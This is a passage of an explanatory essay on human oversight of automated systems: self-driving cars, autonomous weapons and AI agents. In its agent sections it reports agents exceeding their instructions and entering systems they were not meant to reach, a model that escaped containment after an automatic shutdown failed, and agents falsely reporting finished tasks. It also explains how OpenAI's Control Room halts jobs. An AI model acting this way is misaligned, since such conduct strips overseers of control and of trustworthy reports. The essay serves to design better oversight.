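Tracing could fail, as it did with the spraying robot, if the farmer who accepts responsibility for the pigs assumes that "climate control" includes air quality and only the supplier's engineer knows that the controller ignores ammonia. The supplier should list the conditions the controller doesn't respond to, and a named person on the farm should check those conditions. That person should also be told about software updates, because they may make earlier explanations wrong.

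A power cut tests both conditions at once, since pigs in a closed barn can die within hours when the fans stop. Tuyttens and colleagues recommend a backup generator, alarms for lost power or connections, and suppliers who answer at any hour. The alarm should have its own battery and a separate connection, because otherwise the fault that stops the fans may silence it too. The farm should test these measures by cutting the power on a mild day, with staff in the barn ready to open the vents.

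Pigs can't complain the way the neighbour with the damaged vegetables could, so the farm should give its vet access to the barn and its climate records, and agree beforehand that the vet can have the limits changed.

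## Vehicles and weapons

A driverless tractor that fails can usually stop and wait, since it moves at walking pace in an empty field. At that speed, it travels 28 metres in the 20 seconds a supervisor needs to open an alert and react. A car at 100 km/h travels more than 550 metres in that time, and a missile may already have hit its target. Anyone setting up control over a car or a weapon has to plan for people reacting too late to help.

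### Drivers as a safeguard

Engineers grade automated cars on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. From level 4, the car needs no driver in the conditions it was built for, and Calvert notes that people at most monitor it remotely.

Drivers take an average of about 2.7 seconds to respond to a takeover request, according to 129 studies that Bo Zhang and colleagues combined in 2019. Many of those studies simulated emergencies, in which people may grab the wheel before they understand what is happening. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton instead set no time pressure for 26 drivers in a simulator, who needed between 2 and 26 seconds. A car at 70 mph (113 km/h) travels between 60 and 800 metres in that time. Drivers take longer to steer steadily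 again, and needed 35 to 40 seconds in a 2014 experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues.

These drivers at least knew that they had to take over. A level 2 driver may get no warning, because the software can't warn of an obstacle it hasn't detected. The driver has to notice that the car isn't braking when it should. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h normally starts to brake 80 metres before a stationary lorry, but this time it doesn't. The driver takes one second to wonder whether it will and another to reach the pedal. By then only 24 metres are left, and even with hard braking the car hits the lorry at about 70 km/h. A driver who had never handed over control would probably have braked earlier.

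### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 100 metres away. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside marked crossings. When the software finally registered an emergency, it held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

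Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, so the main safeguard left was the operator behind the wheel, who had spent much of the trip looking at a phone. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

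Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and in 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. This resembles a moral crumple zone, in which the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, but the resemblance is imperfect because the operator could have seen Herzberg and was neglecting the main task of the job. Still, Uber had designed that job, and Bainbridge had explained 35 years before the crash why people do such jobs badly.

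In August 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla one-third responsible for the death of a young woman. The driver of the Tesla that killed her was using the company's Autopilot system and had bent down to pick up a phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including punitive damages.

### Cars with two drivers

In 2019, Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio analysed cars that either a person or a computer can drive. They started from three levels of control used in traffic psychology. Strategic control covers the choice of destination and route, tactical control covers manoeuvres such as overtaking, and operational control covers steering and braking. A driver who switches on the automation gives up operational control and often some tactical control as well. According to Calvert's summary, they were concerned that this can leave a gap in responsibility or, worse, a dangerous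 situation in which no human is clearly in control.

In one ranking of human reasons, society's interest in safe roads comes before the driver's immediate intentions. A car that brakes for a child without input from its driver can therefore be under better human control than one whose driver is holding the wheel but daydreaming.

Under this analysis, the failure in Tempe occurred well before the operator looked down. Everyone had a reason to want the car to avoid a person in the road, wherever she was crossing, but the software's predictions didn't reflect that reason. An alert operator might have made up for this, but Uber's engineers could have fixed it in every car.

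The analysis is less useful for measuring how much control each person has. Calvert describes a later "cascade" model that scores how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control. The score could reveal weaknesses in oversight before a crash. But it depends on someone correctly judging each person's knowledge and ability, and Uber's operator might have scored well on paper.

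### Remote assistance

Robotaxi companies have replaced drivers with remote assistants who work in an office. Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities by August 2026, and according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), the cars kept meeting situations their software wasn't prepared for. When a car can't interpret a road closure, for example, it can send its camera images to an assistant, who answers a question or suggests a path. The software still does all the driving and can reject the suggestion, so a slow connection delays the trip but doesn't make the car swerve.

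This arrangement needs few people. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 assistants, some of them in the Philippines, were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Each assistant therefore covered roughly 43 cars, which allows about 1.4 minutes of attention per car per hour, far less than the vineyard company's tractors needed. The arrangement can work only if the cars seldom need help and can wait safely for it.

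When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars handled thousands of dark junctions without help, but they also sent staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed and cars stood in the road. A company that bases its staffing on an average day will have too few people when one event affects the whole fleet. It needs spare staff, or cars that request confirmation less often in situations they can handle.

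Stopping and then moving again can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). As with Monarch's tractors, a robotaxi that has hit something should stay where it is until a person has checked that nobody is underneath.

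### Making a company responsible

Once nobody is driving, the law has to find someone else to answer for the driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns three roles:

- **The authorised self-driving entity**, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers for how the car drives itself.
- **The user-in-charge** sits in the car and may have to take over. While the car drives itself, this person is immune from prosecution for the way it drives.
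- **The licensed operator** is responsible for overseeing trips that have no user-in-charge.

The Act aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Regulators can fine a company or withdraw its authorisation, and hiding safety information can be a crime. Under an earlier law, the insurer compensates victims and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to prove what went wrong in the software.

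When the car signals the user-in-charge to take over, they become legally responsible again after a set period. If regulators set that period at the average takeover time, many drivers would become responsible before they were able to drive. The period should be long enough for people who are slow to take over, and the car should be able to stop safely if nobody responds.

Much of the Act depends on detailed regulations, and as of 2025 the government planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027. California has taken a smaller step with a law that took effect in July 2026. Police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice to its manufacturer, since there is no driver to ticket.

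### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In 2013, the campaign group Article 36 called for individual attacks to remain under "meaningful human control". Some papers credit the phrase to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, but their theory appeared five years later.

In 2015, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, then at a Washington think tank, tried to work out what "meaningful human control" required and identified three elements. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon must be well designed and tested, and its operators must be trained to control it. Horowitz and Scharre also warned against a definition so strict that it would rule out weapons armies had used for decades without controversy. Calvert notes that they criticised the continued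 use of the phrase without agreement on what it meant or how to apply it.

A year later, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes added the requirement that people be able to intervene in time. They also wanted the technology to be predictable, reliable and transparent. Calvert describes these as the most basic requirements on which there was consensus, but that consensus has not held among governments.

### Judgment or control

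The United States uses a different standard. Since 2012, a Pentagon directive has required that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. It said that human judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require controlling it manually.

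A commander can exercise "judgment" before launching a weapon and have no further influence on it, while "control" suggests that the weapon must keep responding to people, or at least stay within limits they set. Varying the level of human involvement is defensible, because shooting down a missile over the sea calls for less of it than attacking a building in a town. But the armed forces that want to use the weapon also decide which level is appropriate.

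Even this standard may change. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, relays a Washington Post account of a national security memorandum that President Trump signed in June 2026. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, whose current version dates from 2023. The government had published no new version by late September.

States that want a treaty say existing law leaves gaps. The laws of war place duties on states and individuals, not on machines, and were not written with automated targeting in mind. Russia and the United States say existing law is sufficient, ThePrint reported in March 2026. Both sides accept that the laws of war apply to these weapons, but they disagree over whether an army can follow those laws without more specific rules about the role of people.

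### The UN talks in 2026

Talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. A group of government experts spent three years drafting possible elements of an agreement. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 version that would have prohibited weapons operating without "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

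By December 2025, the prohibition had softened. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) says that such judgement and control "is needed" to comply with international law, and that states "should" ensure it. It still keeps firm prohibitions on weapons that can't be used lawfully and on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires.

According to Tan, Russian and American diplomats had three further requirements removed from the draft on the final day of the last session. These were that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a person review targets chosen by AI before a strike. Each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) adds that references to explainability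 and traceability were also removed. The final report still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. The group adopted it by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

In November, the member states met in Geneva to decide what to do with it. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement, and that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms.

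Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened overnight. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone, after Russia reportedly objected to both. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the outcome JURIST reports is consistent with this account. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and states will decide only then whether it should be binding.

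The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, without the consensus rule, as states did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That treaty could be much stricter, but it probably wouldn't bind Russia or the United States, which never joined those two. It might still make the weapons harder to sell and to defend in public.

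### Planning limits or approving each strike

The hardest question in these talks is when a person has to act. Article 36 wanted control over individual attacks. The December 2025 draft relies more on control in advance. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person described the kind of target beforehand. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. Turkey went further at the United Nations session in September 2026 and accepted the text on the understanding that control need not mean constant, direct human control at every phase.

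Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, whose work Calvert reviews, distinguish three policies. Under "boxed autonomy", people confine the weapon to an operational box. Under "supervised autonomy", they watch it at all times and intervene when necessary. Under "denied autonomy", a person controls every critical event. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose if-then rules that assign one of these policies to each mission, place and manner of attack, rather than a single policy to every weapon.

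One reason to set limits during planning is that armies already make many decisions about an attack at that stage. Merel Ekelhof argues that control over an attack is distributed among many people, including some with no direct link to the weapon. Commanders, lawyers and intelligence analysts may all have shaped a strike before a pilot takes off. Another reason is that a person may have little time to approve each shot. A ship that detects a missile 6 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second, has 20 seconds to shoot it down. Enemy jamming can also cut the connection between a drone and its operator.

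The weakness of limits set during planning is that the facts can change afterwards. Suppose a drone is allowed to search an area for military lorries, and civilian vehicles enter that area at random, once every five hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives after the commander's last check is 1 − e^(−rt), where r is the rate of arrivals and t is the time since the check. That is about 3 per cent for a ten-minute mission and 45 per cent for a three-hour one. If the area is twice as large, with twice as many arrivals, the chance over three hours is 70 per cent. Limits on time and area are therefore a real form of control, but a commander who sets them loosely has very little control over whom the drone will meet.

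Having a person approve each strike doesn't guarantee control either. In 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that, according to intelligence officers, people had often spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system had marked for bombing in Gaza. The Israeli military disputed the account and said analysts had to examine targets independently. If the officers were right, people had too little time to learn much about the targets they approved, which is the same failure as in the spraying contractor's 45-second reviews but with far worse consequences.

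Many drones in Ukraine are partly automated. An operator chooses a target on the screen, and software guides the drone over the last stretch, where jamming is strongest. The operator has judged that particular target, and the facts can change only in the seconds before the drone reaches it.

The choice should depend on how quickly those facts can change and on who could be in the way. Planning limits and a person who can switch the system off seem enough for a ship defending itself against missiles on the open sea. When a drone searches a town for people to kill, a person should also approve each strike, with a current view of the target and enough time to refuse. If jamming makes that impossible, the drone shouldn't attack. An army would have to give up some lawful strikes under this rule, and armies that expect their enemies to accept no such limit will resist it.

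### Who answers for the harm

The December 2025 draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and nobody in the car industry seriously argues otherwise. But responsibility for cars is shifting from the person at the wheel to the company, while responsibility for weapons stays with the state and its chain of command, with a much smaller role for manufacturers.

| Question | Driverless cars under the British Act | Autonomous weapons |
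|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the machine's behaviour? | The authorised company or licensed operator | The state that used it, and individuals who broke the law |
| Does a victim have to prove who was at fault? | Usually not, because the insurer pays first | Usually, and many victims have no court that will hear them |
| Who investigates? | Public investigators outside the company | Often the armed forces that carried out the attack |
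| What can stop further harm? | Withdrawing the company's authorisation | An order from the same state |

A commander is harder to blame than a careless driver because war crimes usually require intention or something close to it. If an autonomous weapon unexpectedly mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the commander who launched it may have committed no crime, and the engineers may not have either. The state can still owe compensation, but that is little help to a family with no way to claim it. The responsibility gap is much more serious for weapons than for cars, because a car company can pay compensation and lose its permission to operate even if nobody deserves prison.

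Armed forces could borrow from the car sector without waiting for a treaty. They could name the officer who sets each weapon's limits, record what its sensors detected and why it fired, and let investigators from outside the chain of command read the record. The draft calls only for "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents. Without such a record, even an honest investigator may be unable to tell whether the commander set reckless limits or the weapon exceeded sensible ones.

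## Directing AI agents

Unlike a self-driving car or a drone, which does one kind of job, an AI agent may search the web, run software, send messages and pay a bill within a single task. One person can run many agents at once, and together they produce more work than anyone can read. This makes agents the hardest test of the idea that people can act as orchestrators, who set goals and limits without checking every step.

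Most safeguards for AI assistants deal with one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. According to OpenAI, this is no longer enough for models that work for hours, days or weeks, because single actions don't reveal where the whole sequence is leading. In 2026, agents from more than one company went beyond their instructions, and some entered systems they weren't supposed to reach.

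### How agents wear down their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Passi, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh argue that the way companies now design agents makes good oversight unlikely. Users have to get work done with the agent while guarding against its mistakes. The agent keeps asking for permission, and eventually people stop paying attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue.

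To check an agent's work properly, a person has to follow its plan, its written reasoning, the tools it chose and the information it gave to each one. All of this appears quickly and in several places. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will do what its plan says, or assuming that code is correct because it passes automated tests.

Bainbridge's point about fading skills applies here too, and beginners who rely on agents may never learn the skills at all. Passi and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may reward agents for writing them, which would make the next version harder to oversee even if no one intended it.

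The evidence for these claims is uneven. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. The claim about lost skill relies mostly on research into other software, users' own accounts and early findings about people who wrote essays with a language model. The claim about volume is much stronger because arithmetic supports it. If an agent takes 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day, its user has about 14 seconds to review each one, even if they do nothing else.

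Passi and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. Several are familiar from other kinds of oversight, including breaks, rotation, planted errors and regular practice without AI. Others are more specific to agents:

- Before an important approval, the software asks the user a question, such as what evidence would change their mind.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together, so that the user can judge related actions as a whole.
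- Software checks whatever requires no judgment, which leaves people with fewer things to read.
- The employer looks for signs of fatigue, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
- The person who approves an action isn't someone who benefits from it.

Nobody has tested these remedies together. The evidence for making people think first is mixed, since physicians who had to judge heart sounds before seeing an AI's answer did no better overall. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and someone judged on review time can leave the window open without reading. Batches and automatic checks look more promising because they give people less to read instead of requiring more concentration.

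One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Passi and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. People may also adapt by approving faster, which would make the problem worse. Another objection is that better-trained agents won't need overseers. More reliable agents need fewer checks, but somebody still has to measure their reliability. Anyone worried about losing control of advanced AI also has reason not to rely on the agents' good behaviour alone.

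### Which actions people approve

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) examines 50 published agent workflows, mostly for software work. In each one, a person writes down once what starts the work, what the goal is, how the agent checks its results and when it must stop. The agent then repeats the cycle without new instructions at every step.

Thirty-six per cent of the workflows included human approval, mostly before actions that were destructive or financial, changed a live system or affected the outside world. Seventy per cent relied mainly on automatic tests or fixed rules to check results, and only one workflow relied mainly on a person. But a person had to start 78 per cent of the workflows.

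Macedo's figures come from a single public catalogue, which isn't a random sample. They describe how people designed the workflows, so they don't show whether anyone reads the requests. The other 64 per cent weren't necessarily designed carelessly. For example, an agent that writes tests in a separate copy of a program can do little harm, because the owner can delete the copy.

Approval works best immediately before an irreversible action. Macedo cites research in which users trusted plausible plans too readily, so someone who approves a plan may overlook a payment it leads to hours later.

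### How often an agent should ask

When people can undo an agent's actions, deciding when to check its work is mainly a question of time. Frequent checks interrupt the user, but if the user checks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as planning a trip. Seven disliked checking only at the end.

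When a result was wrong, participants usually checked the steps from the beginning until they found the mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The agent's description often didn't match what it had done. In one case, the list of actions gave 4 July as the start of a trip, but the screen showed 9 July.

Zhou and colleagues then built a model that places checks where they minimise the expected time for the whole task. They tested it with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that made mistakes in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took about 14 per cent less time with the model's checks along the way than with one check at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred the model's checks.

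Agents have become much more reliable since that study, so the best interval between checks is probably longer now. A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose a check takes one minute, each step is right with probability p, and inspecting or redoing a step takes 20 seconds. If there are n steps between checks and the first mistake is at step m, the user inspects m steps and the agent redoes n − m + 1, which is always n + 1 steps in total. Each stretch therefore adds an expected 60 + 20(n + 1)(1 − pⁿ) seconds to the agent's normal running time.

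For a job of 30 steps, the added time in minutes is:

| When the user checks | 95% of steps right | 99% right | 99.9% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 31.0 | 30.2 | 30.0 |
| Every 10 steps | 7.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Every 15 steps | 7.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Only at the end | 9.1 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

Of these choices, checking every ten steps is fastest with the least reliable agent, and checking only at the end is fastest with the most reliable one. The calculation assumes that the user always finds the mistake and that the second attempt works. But in the eight-person study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 attempts, although they were looking for one.

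The calculation also includes only time, not whether a mistake can be undone. An agent can't take back a payment to a fraudster the way it can redo an edit to a photograph. Even an agent that gets 99.9 per cent of steps right should therefore ask before making an unusual payment.

### Approving without reading

Passi and colleagues describe approval fatigue but give no figure for how often people approve a request without reading it. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve or refuse every action still approved about 40 per cent of the actions outside the assistant's task, but some of these people may have read the requests and misjudged them.

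An organisation can estimate its own share of unread approvals from how long people take to answer requests. Reading a 120-word request takes about 30 seconds at an ordinary pace, so someone who approves it in three seconds hasn't read it. If 300 of last month's 500 approvals were that fast, at least 60 per cent were unread. The true share could be higher, since someone who answered slowly may have been away from the screen. The organisation can then plant requests for bad actions and count how many people approve.

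### Setting limits and checking that they work

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes a cycle in which a person sets limits for an agent, inspects the results and revises the limits. This lets the person direct the agent without approving each step, but they also have to check that the agent has understood the limits.

Managers already direct people in much this way, but they rely on more than written instructions. New employees learn what matters from colleagues, and a manager who doubts whether they have understood can ask them. A person directing an agent has to spell out much more, and the agent's good answers are weak evidence that it has understood, because it can explain a rule correctly and still break it.

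As with the spraying robot, a better test is to change the rule and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. The paper's AI secretary also handles mail for the professor who heads the research group and wants unpublished manuscripts kept confidential. The professor could run the secretary on a copy of the mailbox with and without that rule. If the secretary forwards the same manuscripts both times, the rule has no effect.

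Even an agent that passes this test needs limits that don't depend on its understanding. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* combines restrictions inside the agent's software and barriers outside it with training to respond to the stated reasons. One barrier could be a mail system that blocks any file from the manuscripts folder.

Inspection has to cover patterns too, as the declined student meetings showed. If the secretary sends out half a dozen manuscripts, each for a good reason, confidential work may spread further than the professor would have allowed. Inspection can also reveal expectations the professor never wrote down and give people affected by the agent a chance to object. For inspection to be useful, the records must be something a person can read, not a million separate justifications, and changes to the instructions must take effect quickly.

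### Cases nobody foresaw

An agent that works in many settings will meet cases its instructions don't cover, because nobody can foresee them all. According to the paper, the instructions needn't be complete, because they include considerations for unclear cases and conditions for handing over to a person, and each inspection adds something that was missing. Many of these considerations come with a person's job, such as a professor's duty to students.

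This reply is convincing when early mistakes are small enough to learn from, but less so when the first mistake could be ruinous, because the revision then comes too late. Handing unusual cases over to a person also fails if the agent doesn't recognise them. Fixed limits on money, access and running time help with both problems, because they work even if neither the person nor the agent saw the danger.

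The paper accepts that people can follow the method just for show, keeping tidy instructions and inspection records that change nothing. It also concludes that people should postpone using the agent for high-risk work unless they can state the limits in a usable form, read the results and make revisions take effect.

### What it takes to stop an agent

An agent may run as many jobs on many computers, so there may be no single machine to switch off. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company contains its models from training to release. The safeguards include a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, named after the system, the 35 seconds start when a person or a monitoring system decides to intervene.

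The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how Control Room stops a job. Every job needs permission each time it requests more output from a model. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the job's next request fails. This can take up to 35 seconds because the computers store permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests until it is working again.

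Fast stopping therefore requires a list of everything that is running, a checkpoint that every job must pass through, and a default of refusing jobs when that checkpoint fails. Someone must also notice the problem. During a September incident, before OpenAI announced Control Room, monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. If the person who saw the alert had immediately used a working 35-second stop, the run would have ended after about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours.

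Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending an email. Whoever stops it therefore needs a record of its actions and a way to reverse as many of them as possible.

### An agent in the farm office

Suppose the farmer with four driverless tractors gives an agent the job of ordering supplies, such as diesel, spare parts, twine and herbicide. The farm places about 25 orders a week. The farmer wants the right supplies to arrive on time at a fair price, and decides what the agent may do:

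| Kind of order | What happens |
|---|---|
| A usual item from a usual supplier, for up to €300 | The agent orders it, as long as such orders total no more than €1,500 that week. |
| An order between €300 and €3,000, one that would exceed the weekly total, or any order for herbicide or from a new supplier | The farmer approves it first. |
| A payment to a supplier whose bank details have changed | The farmer phones the supplier on a number the farm already had. |
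| An order above €3,000, a loan, or a change to the agent's own limits | The agent can't do this. |

The weekly limit of €1,500 on spending without approval is as important as the limit for each order. Without it, a faulty agent that placed one €300 order a minute could spend €18,000 in an hour.

Cheng and Cheng recommend handling approvals in a separate system that several agents can share. On the farm, that system and the payment card enforce the limits, so the limits still apply if the agent misunderstands them. Cheng and Cheng also suggest deciding when the agent asks, whom it asks, what kind of answer it needs and how the request reaches the person. The farmer gets requests for urgent parts by text message and all other requests in a list at six in the evening. If the farmer is away, a partner answers. Either of them can approve, refuse or change an order, and if nobody answers, the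 agent orders nothing.

Each approval request shows the product, quantity, price, last price paid and delivery date. The approval system takes these from the supplier's order form instead of the agent's summary, which may not match what the agent did. About five orders a week need approval, and at four minutes each they take 20 minutes, so the farmer has time to check them properly.

Before the agent spends any money, the farmer tries it on invented cases in a test account. In one, a supplier offers to bill a €600 part as two parts at €300 each. In another, an unknown seller offers cheap herbicide. The farmer also lowers the limit for a single order from €300 to €200 and checks that the agent starts asking about orders between €200 and €300.

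The approval system keeps a log that the agent can't alter. It records each order, the agent's reason, the rule that allowed it, and who approved it and when. Every Friday, the farmer spends 15 minutes reviewing the totals by supplier and product, and compares five random orders with the delivery notes, because an agent's own reports can be wrong. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* cites tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't.

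After a month, the farmer finds two problems in the log. The agent saved €40 on a hydraulic hose that took nine days to arrive, leaving a tractor idle during the harvest. It also bought twine whenever the price fell, and the barn now holds enough for three years. Each order was within the limits and looked sensible by itself. The farmer adds a rule that speed comes before price for parts that keep a machine running, and sets a maximum stock for each product.

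When something goes wrong, the farmer also needs to know who has to explain it and fix it. The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, which on the farm might look like this:

| What failed | Example | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions | The farmer never said that delivery time matters. | The farmer |
| Turning the instructions into settings | The software treats the weekly limit as a daily one. | The software company |
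| Following the instructions | The settings are right, but the agent gets around them. | The software company |
| Inspection | The log showed the growing pile of twine for three weeks, and nobody looked. | The farmer, or the company if the log was unreadable |

According to the paper, the person who directs an agent owes an explanation for harm within their area of responsibility, even if they did nothing wrong. If a farmer's agent cancels a large order that a supplier has already prepared, the supplier can fairly ask the farmer why. The farmer may have a good answer, and owing one doesn't decide who is to blame or who pays.

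The farm's stop button blocks the card, removes the agent's access to email and supplier accounts, and lists all open orders so that someone can cancel them. It works through the bank and the account providers, so it doesn't need the agent's cooperation. If the approval system fails, the card refuses every payment the agent attempts. The farm keeps a week's supply of diesel so that nobody hesitates to press the button during the harvest for fear of running out. In a quiet week, the farmer presses the button and measures how long it takes for a test order to fail.

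One week a month, the farmer orders everything by hand. This takes an extra two hours, but it keeps the farmer familiar enough with prices and suppliers to notice when one of the agent's orders looks wrong.
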